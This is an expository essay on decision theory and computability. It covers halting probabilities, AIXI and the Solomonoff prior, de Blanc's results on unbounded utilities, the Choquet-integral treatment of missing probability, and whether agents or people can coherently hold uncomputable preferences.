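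In 2015, the year before *Logical Induction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about whether a probability of halting was possible or necessary. Wei Dai argued that agents have to make decisions that depend on whether programs halt. An agent might have to decide, for example, whether to spend resources looking for a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, a large class of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A program that looks for such an algorithm may never halt. Wei Dai asked how the agent could decide without something that serves as the probability that the program will halt. He expected that a full understanding of logical uncertainty would provide such a probability for every program.

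Kosoy expected logical uncertainty only to give agents with scarce resources estimates of hard computations. She doubted that any computable object could reasonably be interpreted as the probability that a program halts, and she didn't think the agent needs one. Her argument about open-ended searches applies here. An agent with upper semicontinuous utility only has to estimate whether the search will succeed by some finite time T.

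Logical induction partly supports both Wei Dai's view and Kosoy's. Its prices are computable, they converge, and no efficient trader can exploit them, which is much of what Wei Dai hoped for. But if a machine runs forever and there is no proof that it does, the price converges to a wrong number that the theorems barely constrain, so Kosoy had reason for her doubt. The inductor is more reliable about whether a program halts by a given deadline, which is the question Kosoy thought sufficient.

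A deadline is enough for Kosoy's example because the agent hopes for an event that loses its value if it comes too late, but it isn't enough for an agent who fears an event. Suppose a machine is running, you will lose 2 units if it ever halts, and you can give up 1 unit to destroy it. Your utility is upper semicontinuous, but you lose the same 2 units however late the machine halts. You should give up the 1 unit only if the chance that the machine ever halts is above 1/2. If the machine is Antihydra, the coin-flip estimate is a good reason not to. If it is the machine with a 2/5 chance of halting, your expected loss is 0.8 units, so you should refuse to give up 1 unit but agree to give up 0.7. Both decisions use an estimate of the chance that the machine ever halts, the kind of probability Wei Dai was asking for.

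## Agents that start from a universal prior

In most of the cases so far, the difficulty came from what the agent wanted. An agent can also want something simple but have beliefs that no program can compute. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI only wants to collect rewards, but it considers every computable environment it might be in, so computing its beliefs runs into the halting problem.

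### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

AIXI's beliefs build on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal machine that prints its output one symbol at a time and never erases any of it, and feed it fair coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output starts with x:

M(x) = the sum of 1/2ᴸ over all programs whose output starts with x,

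where L is the number of flips the machine has read when it finishes printing x. Strings with a simple pattern have short programs, so they get high probabilities. To predict the symbol after x, we divide M(x0) or M(x1) by M(x).

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, quote Solomonoff's guarantee for these predictions. If a computable random process generates the data, the expected sum of the squared errors over all time is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. The total is finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

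Like Chaitin's constant, M(x) is lower semicomputable but not computable. A search can add up the weights of the programs that have printed x so far, but more programs may print x later. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. We can't leave these programs out, because no algorithm can determine which programs will never print again.

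AIXI uses a version of this prior for environments that respond to its actions. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It gives each environment a weight of roughly 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program, and updates these weights as it observes more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. If the discount is computable, the total discounted reward is a computable function of the history, and only AIXI's beliefs are uncomputable.

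According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI automatically balances exploring against exploiting what it knows, because the expectation it maximises includes its uncertainty. But Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI explores too little to overcome the biases of its prior, so it may never learn to act as well as possible.

### Utilities without an upper limit

AIXI's rewards are bounded and discounted, so its expected total is always finite. The mathematician Peter de Blanc asked what happens if utility has no upper limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent knows the function's output for finitely many inputs and is considering a new input, k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

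1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the data.
2. These probabilities have a computable lower bound. Given a program for any such function, an algorithm can find a positive fraction that is no higher than the function's probability.
3. The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Every unbounded computable utility meets this condition.

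A prior that gives each program of length L a weight of 1/2ᴸ meets the first two assumptions. The expected utility of trying k is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of f's probability times the utility of f(k). De Blanc proves that infinitely many terms of this sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

The reason is that a short program can produce an enormous number. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for input k, ignoring those that never halt. B is related to the busy beaver function, and it exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n.

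1. For each program, build a hypothesis that fits the data. For any untested input, the hypothesis runs the program on k, gets a number N, and searches for an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least N. The search succeeds because utility is unbounded.
2. Among the first n programs, one outputs B(n). The hypothesis built from it gives the agent at least B(n) units, gained or lost.
3. The lower bound on probabilities is computable, so there is a computable function q such that this hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(n).
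4. B(n) is larger than q(n) infinitely often. Each time, the probability times the absolute utility is at least 1.

De Blanc's 2009 paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends this to an agent that acts repeatedly and values endless sequences of perceptions. If a program can confirm arbitrarily high utilities from finite records, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If it can also confirm arbitrarily low ones, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

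Suppose an agent watches a machine and gets one unit of utility for each step the machine runs before halting, or nothing if it never halts. A finite record can confirm a payoff of any size, so the agent's expected utility is infinite whatever she does.

The agent who gets 2 units if a machine halts doesn't have this problem. Her expected utility is 2 times a probability, so it lies between 0 and 2. The bounded extinction preferences also avoid the problem, including those harder than the halting problem. These expectations exist even if no algorithm can compute them. The glider maximizer avoids the problem too, because its discount keeps its total utility below a fixed limit.

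De Blanc considers a bounded utility the simplest solution, but he also mentions uncomputable utility functions. For example, an agent might value a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. This utility is unbounded, but de Blanc notes that its expectation is finite. This holds under a prior that gives the ith program a weight of about 1/2ⁱ, because the complexity of what program i prints grows no faster than the logarithm of i.

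The Solomonoff prior gives complex hypotheses enough weight that their expected complexity is infinite. Sequences that encode a whole number are enough to show this. Up to a constant factor, the numbers with k binary digits have a total weight of at least 1/k², and most of them have a complexity of about k. Each k therefore adds at least about 1/k to the expectation, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

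### An attempted counterexample

In an online discussion, someone who had found the 2007 proof too hard to follow tried to refute the theorem with an example. The utility of an output is the output itself, so utility is unbounded. The ith hypothesis has probability 3/4ⁱ and never gives an output above 2ⁱ. It therefore contributes at most 3/2ⁱ to the expected utility, which is at most 3 in total.

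The arithmetic is right, but the critic had chosen which hypotheses to include, whereas de Blanc requires every computable function that fits the data. A commenter showed that the critic's list leaves some out, and the critic conceded the point. For example, a computable function can match the fourth hypothesis on every input tested so far and give quite different outputs on all the others. It fits the data equally well, so the agent must give it a positive probability.

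Another participant suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility, so that very large payoffs become very improbable. This conflicts with the requirement of a computable lower bound, because an algorithm would have to find a positive bound for a program before knowing whether the program ever produces a payoff, and some programs never do.

One commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell because it relies on this requirement. The requirement is natural for an agent that weights hypotheses by their length. But an agent may ignore some hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out, for instance that the laws of physics will fail on a particular day. The theorem then doesn't apply, and an unbounded utility can have a finite expectation.

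### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approach its behaviour, even with unlimited time. They work out how far the Solomonoff prior and AIXI meet this standard.

| What the agent needs | How uncomputable it is |
|---|---|
| The Solomonoff prior of a string | Lower semicomputable |
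| The probability of the next symbol | Limit computable |
| The prior without programs that stop printing | Not limit computable, for some universal machines |
| The expected reward of AIXI's best policy | Limit computable |
| A policy within a fixed distance of the best | Limit computable |
| An exactly optimal policy | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The probability of the next symbol is harder to approximate than the prior because it is a ratio. An algorithm can approach the numerator and the denominator from below, but the ratio may rise or fall as these estimates improve.

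An exactly optimal policy is even harder to compute because two actions can have equal value. No finite amount of estimation can confirm such a tie, even though either action would then be fine. An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem. If it also knows that it is in a particular computable environment that never stops producing observations, and the agent's discount is computable, a program can compute a nearly optimal policy.

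AIXI isn't computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could compute its policy. We could then build an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI follows the policy. If AIXI ever deviates, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step.

This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w. As AIXI followed its policy and received no reward, it would learn to expect less, and its expected reward would eventually fall below w. But on a scale where 1 is the highest possible value, the expected reward for departing from the policy would be at least w. AIXI would therefore prefer to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

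In Hutter's original definition for an endless future, AIXI counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter's earlier paper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), gives an example where this leads to a bad choice. One action yields a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other yields a tiny reward followed by endless steps with no reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the tiny reward because it ignores any reward in a history that ends.

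This definition also makes the agent harder to approximate. For some universal machines, anyone who had even a nearly optimal policy could use it to decide every Π2 question. An environment can run a series of searches and produce each further observation only after the next search succeeds, so it continues forever exactly if every search succeeds. That condition has the same logical form as the wish that organisms keep reappearing forever. The table uses the later definition, which counts every reward the agent receives.

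### Missing probability as death or ignorance

AIXI aims to maximize a sum of rewards, but an agent might care about something that no reward signal measures. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow any continuous utility function over histories in place of this sum. They then have to decide how to handle programs that stop printing, because the agent needs a value for every history and these programs specify only the beginning of one.

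Wyeth and Hutter consider two readings of the missing probability. Many researchers treat it as the chance that the agent dies and its history ends there. On this reading, the agent must also assign utilities to finite histories, and can then calculate an ordinary expectation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, where the history continues but the hypothesis doesn't predict how.

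On the ignorance reading, the agent has a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. To turn this set into a single number, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that doesn't require probabilities to add up. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

the integral, from b = 0 to infinity, of ν(u ≥ b),

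where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent can be sure of getting at least b units. With ordinary probabilities, this is the usual expectation. With missing probability, it is the lowest expectation in the set, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open.

Suppose an agent's hypotheses give a probability of 0.6 to histories worth 10 units and 0.3 to histories worth 4, and leave 0.1 unassigned. If the worst possible continuation is worth 2 units, the Choquet integral is 6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 7.4. If the unassigned 0.1 is instead the probability of death, and death is worth −20 units, the expected utility is 6 + 1.2 − 2 = 5.2.

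The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In an example from the paper, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. A safe action always yields 1. A risky action yields 2, but each time it has a 1/2 chance of leading the environment to produce nothing more.

| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
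| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the agent treats the missing probability as death, it prefers the safe policy. If it treats it as ignorance, the worst it can imagine is a reward of 1 at every later step. The chance that the environment breaks off at step t is 1/2ᵗ, and a reward of 1 from then on is worth 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. Weighted by these chances and summed over t, the rewards add 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, so the agent that assumes the worst prefers it and is less cautious than the agent that expects to die.

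The two readings agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. The worst continuation then gives no further reward, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case AIXI's usual value is the Choquet integral, so their theory includes ordinary AIXI.

### Which utilities the generalised agent can have

Wyeth and Hutter require continuity so that a best policy exists, and they show why it is needed with an example much like the button with a reward for waiting. The preference that assigns 2 units if a machine halts is discontinuous over endless records, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

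It does cover some uncomputable utilities, such as the earlier one in which sunshine on day n is worth 1/2ⁿ only if the nth Turing machine halts. A program can approximate this utility from below by running the machines and adding 1/2ⁿ for each sunny day n once the nth machine halts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a continuous utility is lower semicomputable and never negative, the Choquet value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable. A program can therefore approximate that value from below for the sunshine utility too.

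The worst-case assumption makes this possible. At any stage, the algorithm has computed only part of the probability that the agent's hypotheses give to each continuation. It counts the rest as leading to the worst possible outcome. As it computes more of the probability, it replaces the worst case with an outcome at least as good, so its estimate never falls.

If missing probability is treated as the probability of death, the estimate can fall. Suppose all rewards are negative and death is worth 0 from then on. When the algorithm finds that a history continues, it replaces that 0 with a negative value. Wyeth and Hutter, citing earlier work, note that agents with such rewards also have a reason to seek death.

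Missing probability is also ambiguous for preferences about extinction. If a hypothesis describes a living universe up to some step and then nothing, it isn't clear whether life has died out. The Choquet integral is defined for any bounded preference of this kind, even a discontinuous one. Under it, an agent who fears extinction would count the missing probability as extinction, and one who hopes for extinction would count it as survival. Two agents with the same prior and opposite preferences would therefore act as if they had different beliefs.

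The computational advantage is limited. Leike and Hutter needed only limit computable values to approximate AIXI, so values that can be approximated from below don't directly improve their result. Values also often lose this property when an agent updates on its observations, although a policy that was optimal at the start almost certainly remains so. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and say they may instead look for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. They also plan to study a larger class of utilities, including some higher in the hierarchy of Σ and Π levels, where the harder extinction preferences belong.

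### Whether to consider uncomputable universes

The Solomonoff prior covers only universes that a program can generate, with or without coin flips. In a 2015 exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, Wei Dai thought an agent should also give some probability to uncomputable universes. Kosoy disagreed because the agent is itself computable and can't directly evaluate such hypotheses.

They tested this with an imaginary alien artifact that might be a halting oracle. We give it programs, and it outputs whether each one halts. Kosoy first supposed that every answer we can check agrees with a proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The simplest explanation would then be that the artifact's answers match what ZFC proves, not that it is an oracle.

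Wei Dai then posed a harder case, in which the artifact always answers within a fixed time, never contradicts ZFC or itself, and also gives sensible answers to questions ZFC can't settle. Kosoy replied that she would conclude that the artifact uses a stronger theory, perhaps a simple one that humans haven't thought of. Wei Dai objected that any such theory leaves some questions unanswered, but the artifact always answers. With enough tests, we could rule out one simple theory after another, and the oracle hypothesis should become more likely, unless we had given it a probability of zero from the start.

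Kosoy then offered a more general argument. The artifact's answers can be written as an infinite string x of 0s and 1s. The string x is testable if some program can read any infinite string and print probabilities that converge to 1 if that string is x and to 0 otherwise. Kosoy claimed that every testable string is computable.

She didn't spell out the proof, but it can be short. From some step n on, the program's probabilities for x stay above 1/2. Every other string gets a probability below 1/2 at some step after n, when the program has read only finitely many of its symbols. The compactness argument that gave computable utilities a horizon then shows that the program needs only a bounded number of symbols to reject every continuation of a wrong beginning. We can therefore compute each symbol of x by trying both possibilities and waiting until the program has rejected all continuations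 of one. The answers to the halting problem aren't computable, so no program can test for them in this sense.

The argument depends on the artifact giving only yes-or-no answers. If it also gave the step at which each halting machine halts, we could expose a false yes by running the machine for that many steps, and a false no by running the machine until it halted. But some of these step numbers would be far too long to print within Wei Dai's fixed time.

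An agent with the Solomonoff prior hardly needs the oracle hypothesis to predict which Turing machines halt. Suppose it predicts, in order, whether each of the first million machines halts. A program that contains the number of these machines that halt can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, then print every answer correctly. That number takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes C bits, the prior gives the correct answers a probability of at least 2^-(20 + C). Each time the agent predicts wrongly, the probability of the correct answers so far at least halves. It can therefore make at most 20 + C mistakes in a million predictions, even though it gives the oracle hypothesis no probability.

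This supports Kosoy's view that finite explanations are enough for any finite set of answers. But no single program explains all the answers, so Wei Dai is right that each explanation eventually fails. The agent must keep switching to longer programs, and it can never believe the artifact will be right about every machine. This matters if the agent cares whether the artifact is a true oracle.

Wei Dai suggested basing the prior on machines that have a halting oracle, so that the agent could consider such a universe. Those machines still couldn't solve their own halting problem, and he didn't know how to make an agent care about all possible mathematical structures. Kosoy thought that only computable things exist at the most basic level. Wei Dai accepted that she might be right, but wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built this assumption into an AI, since the AI might be unable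 to reason its way out of it.

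## Whether a computable agent can have an uncomputable preference

AIXI wants something computable but has uncomputable beliefs. The opposite case, a computable agent with an uncomputable preference, can look like a contradiction. Demski said that many people he knew would find it natural to ask what it could even mean for humans to have uncomputable utilities, unless the brain is itself uncomputable. We can set out the argument behind this question in three steps:

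1. To prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it.
2. A computable agent's choices are the output of an algorithm.
3. So an algorithm can describe everything the agent prefers.

### Piles of stones

A commenter in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* imagines that all programs are numbered and that an agent says she wants piles of stones whose sizes are the numbers of the programs that never halt. No algorithm can tell her which programs these are. The commenter says she will instead build piles for the programs she thinks never halt, either because she has a proof or because they pass some rough test. Her behaviour therefore reveals a different utility from the uncomputable one she professes.

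This is right about her behaviour if she must make one final decision about each size. Her decisions then follow an algorithm, so they can't match the true list. She must make infinitely many mistakes, because a program could correct any finite number of them with a table.

But suppose she can also take piles down. On day n she builds a pile of n stones, runs each of the first n programs for n steps, and removes the pile of any program that halts. She eventually removes every pile for a halting program and leaves the rest standing forever. Some of the standing piles may be wrong on any day, but in the long run she has exactly the piles she wanted. Her goal is limit computable, and her method is an example of what *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls an "anytime algorithm".

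### Being wrong by one's own standards

A doctor who prescribes the drug she believes will cure her patient wants the patient to be cured, not just to prescribe a drug she believes in. If the drug fails, she hasn't got what she wanted. The commenter's reasoning about the stones would also apply to her and to almost everyone who acts under uncertainty.

The difference between wanting a truth and wanting a belief also affects choices. Suppose a pile is worth 1 unit if its program never halts and −1 if it does, while building nothing is worth 0. The agent gives the program a 0.7 chance of never halting, so building its pile has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Someone then offers her a sealed envelope containing a proof of whether the program halts. If she reads the proof before deciding, she builds the pile only if the program never halts, which raises her expected utility to 0.7, so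 the envelope is worth 0.3 units to her.

Now take an agent who wants piles for programs that she believes never halt, and who counts a probability of 0.7 as belief. Her pile is already worth 1 unit to her. If she reads the proof, there is a 0.3 chance that she will lose both the belief and the unit. She should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 units to keep the envelope closed. She would also want to take a pill that convinced her that every program runs forever.

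A defender of the argument can include the first agent's interest in proofs in the description of what she wants. Perhaps she wants piles for programs that ZFC proves never halt. A search can list these programs, but no algorithm can decide whether a given program is on the list. Suppose one could. For any program p, we can write a program q that halts if p outputs 1 and loops forever if p outputs 0. The algorithm would then classify q as listed if p outputs 0 and as unlisted if p outputs 1. But p could run the algorithm on q and output 1 if it classifies q as listed and 0 if it doesn't, so the algorithm would be wrong about q either way.

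Or perhaps she wants piles for programs that ZFC doesn't prove to halt. If a program halts, ZFC can prove it from a record of the run. So unless ZFC also proves that some program halts when it doesn't, these are exactly the programs that never halt, and this is the original preference in other words.

### What a program's choices reveal

The second step of the argument is true but easy to misread. An algorithm determines what the agent does given what she observes, but her observations may come from any source. Her program might include an instruction to trust a halting oracle if she finds one. With a real oracle, she would build every pile correctly the first time. She could never be certain that it was an oracle, but her readiness to use one is part of her disposition to choose.

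One participant in the discussion of OrphanWilde's puzzle argued that all utility functions are computable because the universe is, and another replied that this doesn't follow. A short phrase such as "the programs that never halt" describes a set that no algorithm can decide, yet a computable agent can store the phrase, reason about it and act on her conclusions. Her program has to contain a description of her goal, but not a test for whether she has achieved it.

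In one sense, every computable agent still maximises a computable utility. Suppose an agent gets 1/2ⁿ units of utility for each step n at which she does what her program prescribes. A program can compute this utility to any precision, and she always gets the maximum. But the same construction works for an agent who picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If our collector of stones pays for a proof, the constructed utility accounts for this only by awarding her points for paying. She can never make a mistake by this standard, so we can't use it to learn what she was trying to do.

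We could instead take her utility to be her current estimate of each program's value. Those estimates are computable but, like the ones based on a logical inductor, they can differ for two programs that compute the same function. She would regard such a difference as an error and correct it if she saw a proof that the two programs agree. If we treated the estimates as her real preferences, we would have to say that she cares about this difference, even though she wants to ignore it.

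### "Never" or "not for a very long time"

A more modest version of the argument is harder to answer. Any real agent has a finite brain and a finite life, so perhaps nothing about her makes it true that she cares about whether a program never halts, rather than about the computable question of whether it runs for some enormous number of steps D.

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about addition. All the sums someone has done are compatible with her meaning addition, but also with her meaning a rule that gives different answers for numbers larger than any she has added. Her dispositions don't settle which she means, because they are finite too and include dispositions to make mistakes.

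The collector's response to proofs can show whether her preference has any particular deadline that we can write down. Suppose the suggested deadline D is a billion billion. We show her a program that counts up to a tower of a hundred twos and then halts, along with a short proof that it halts. The program will run for far longer than D, so if she takes down its pile, her preference doesn't have this deadline.

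This test can't exclude every deadline. She can read only finitely many proofs in her life, so there is a longest running time that any of them could establish for a program that halts. A later deadline fits everything she would ever do, but to specify it we have to refer to the limits of her reading, which play no part in her own account of what she wants. "Never" is the simpler interpretation, and we use the same preference for simplicity when we take someone who has added only small numbers to mean addition. Anyone who rejects this reasoning for halting would have to explain why it is acceptable for arithmetic.

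### Having to use a utility

Even if uncomputable preferences are possible, there might be good reasons to exclude them from a theory of rational choice. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that an agent has to use its utility in computations, though he hopes readers will find this reason unconvincing. It is most persuasive if we imagine an agent that feeds each possible plan to a utility module and keeps the plan with the highest score, because a module that never returned a score would be useless to that agent.

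People often pursue ends they can't evaluate, like the general who can see which moves help him win the war but can't calculate his chance of victory. Another commenter on Demski's post suggested why this works. There may be no program that can determine who won in every possible state of the world, because it would never reach a verdict in some strange cases. But if those cases are improbable enough, the general can ignore them.

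Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the general has a test that gives the right verdict except in strange cases, where it gives none. Suppose also that these cases have a probability of at most 0.01 under each of his plans. If he counts them all as defeats, he underestimates each plan by at most 0.01, so a plan that scores more than 0.01 above another is better. But he needs to know an upper bound on the probability of the strange cases, and in Kosoy's example of a random program, no algorithm can supply arbitrarily tight bounds.

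An agent also needs much more than computability to use a utility. *Against utility functions*, an online essay, lists hidden assumptions in applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, including that an agent knows its utilities to arbitrary precision and can compute them in time to make decisions. A utility that takes a trillion years to compute is computable, but it doesn't help an agent who has to choose today. One commenter suggested that Demski ask for efficient computability instead, and Demski replied that he was thinking along the same lines. Another remarked that an agent that had to remember the entire history of the world would run out of storage before computability became a problem. If we exclude the halting preference because nobody can use it directly, we should exclude most computable utilities as well.

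### Feedback and best policies

An agent that learns from experience needs feedback, and it can never observe that a machine has run forever. The impossibility result about goals stated in temporal logic seems to support excluding preferences about such facts. Yang and colleagues write that if an objective is not learnable in their sense, there is no hope of ensuring that an agent learns a nearly optimal policy.

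But the obstacle there is the number of trials, not the difficulty of computing the objective. For the part of their later work that counts only trials, the researchers assume an oracle that reads a whole infinite path and returns its exact value. Their result therefore covers continuous objectives that are uncomputable, such as the utility of sunshine on days whose Turing machines halt. So the need to learn is a reason to favour continuity rather than computability. It is a weak reason to call a preference irrational, since the wish never to reach a bad state fails the same standard. Yang and colleagues point out that some approaches choose easier objectives, while others keep the objective and accept a weaker guarantee.

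Demski considers human judgement as a different source of feedback for artificial agents. If a system keeps putting off pressing a button, and the people it works for would tell it that this is foolish and it should press now, their judgement can correct it even though nobody can observe that it will never press. This only works if people can recognise the mistake, and Demski accepts that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever.

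A better objection to some discontinuous utilities is that they may have no best policy. But some uncomputable utilities do have one, such as that of the guardian who wants life never to end.

### Whether generality needs a motive

Kosoy asks whether we need uncomputable utilities at all. She distrusts generalisation for its own sake and would rather understand the simplest non-trivial case thoroughly before deciding which generalisations are possible or desirable. She thinks researchers don't yet understand rational agents with computable utilities that well.

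This is a good reason for a researcher to study computable utilities first, but it gives us no reason to think that someone who cares about halting is confused. Kosoy herself can imagine preferring that certain computations have results with certain properties, which is close to a halting preference. She objects to preferences so abstract that she can't tell what they are about. When Demski suggested that people might value beautiful things that nobody observes, she asked what counts as a thing and what it means for a thing to exist. She wanted an example as clear as an agent that maximizes the number of diamonds.

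Demski wants generality so that his theory doesn't rule out human preferences in advance. He also suspects it will help establish what agents can learn, but he says he hasn't tested this. His main motive is therefore only as strong as the evidence that people have preferences of this kind.

### Candidates among human preferences

Many people hope that humanity will never die out, and a religious order might promise to keep a lamp burning forever. A person's promise to keep a secret is different, because it normally binds her only while she lives, and a program can check every day of a human life. Mathematicians want the axioms they use to be consistent, and some people want their values to be the ones they would hold after unlimited reflection.

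| What someone wants | What a finite record can confirm |
|---|---|
| Humanity never dies out | Only failure |
| The order never lets the lamp go out | Only failure |
| Whatever axioms she adopts are consistent | Only failure |
| Her values are those that endless reflection would settle on | Neither success nor failure, in general |

**The universe may be finite.** According to *1266*, an entry in the web comic wiki explain xkcd, every physical program eventually halts because the power fails, cosmic rays corrupt the memory, the silicon corrodes, or the universe runs down. The same reasoning suggests that humanity and the lamp can't last forever either.

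If someone is certain that history has a last day, her preference is computable, because a program can read the whole record and stop. But a preference can also cover possibilities that she considers unlikely. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a universe in which humanity could last forever, and endless survival is worth 100 units more to her than any finite future. An act that raises the chance of endless survival in that universe by ten percentage points is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1 units. This is a small amount, but it could decide between two otherwise equally good acts.

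People discount the future. Someone who discounts by 1% a year considers extinction in a thousand years about 23,000 times less bad than extinction today. Few people who care about humanity's survival would accept that on reflection. Many instead give the distant future less weight because humanity may not be there to enjoy it, which is a matter of probability and doesn't change the utility.

A preference for humanity to last forever can make no difference to some choices. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out in every century, it lasts 100 centuries on average and its chance of lasting forever is zero. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the average to 1,000 centuries but leaves the chance of lasting forever at zero. If the risk is instead 1% in the first century and halves in each later one, the risks add up to 2%, so humanity has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. Someone who cares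 only about whether humanity lasts forever would see no benefit in the cut to 0.1% and an enormous benefit in making the risk keep falling. Someone who discounts the future would value both. The two preferences can therefore lead to different choices, even though nobody will ever observe that humanity lasts forever.

**No observation could confirm that the preference is satisfied.** But we normally allow people to care about things they will never be able to check. The philosopher Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger with a serious illness and wanting her to be cured. If she later recovers, his desire has come true even if he never hears of it. People also make wills and plant trees that will mature after their deaths. If people want humanity to survive, no human could observe even the failure of that desire. It would be odd to object to such desires only when the reason they can't be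 checked is that the future is endless.

These replies show that someone could want humanity to last forever, but they don't show that this preference is common. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after one's own death, and argues that many of our projects would then seem pointless. This is evidence that people care about what happens after they die. But Scheffler's example concerns an early end, and someone could be appalled by that while finding a billion years almost as good as forever. Most people have probably never had to distinguish a billion years from forever. Demski himself finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

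The mathematician who wants consistent axioms is a better candidate. For any one list of axioms, a trivial program prints the right answer about whether it is consistent. But her attitude covers every list she might adopt, and no algorithm can tell for each list whether a contradiction follows. The size of the universe makes no difference, because a contradiction can follow from the axioms even if there isn't enough matter to write out its proof.

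She might care only about contradictions that someone could find. To test this, suppose the sealed envelope contains a short, convincing argument that her axioms lead to a contradiction, but that any proof of the contradiction would be too long for anyone to write down. If she would give up the axioms for that reason alone, she cares about more than the contradictions people can find.

Demski offers the last candidate, someone who sees value both as a classical economist does and as a hippie does. The two outlooks mostly concern different things, so she can't just average them and has to work out how to combine them. Demski sees no reason to assume that this philosophical work ever ends. Her judgements might keep improving, as a logical inductor's prices do, without becoming a finished utility function. If they converge and an algorithm describes her reflection, the values she is approaching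 are limit computable, but they need not be computable.

Kosoy would instead describe this person as having preferences that change over time. She doesn't expect any mathematical principle to dictate how an economist's values should combine with a hippie's. Kosoy's description is enough if the person acts on whatever they value at the moment. But suppose the person would pay today to learn what they would conclude after another century of thought, and would act on the answer. Their current values then include a wish to follow their later ones, just as the collector of stones wants her piles to match the truth rather than her present beliefs.
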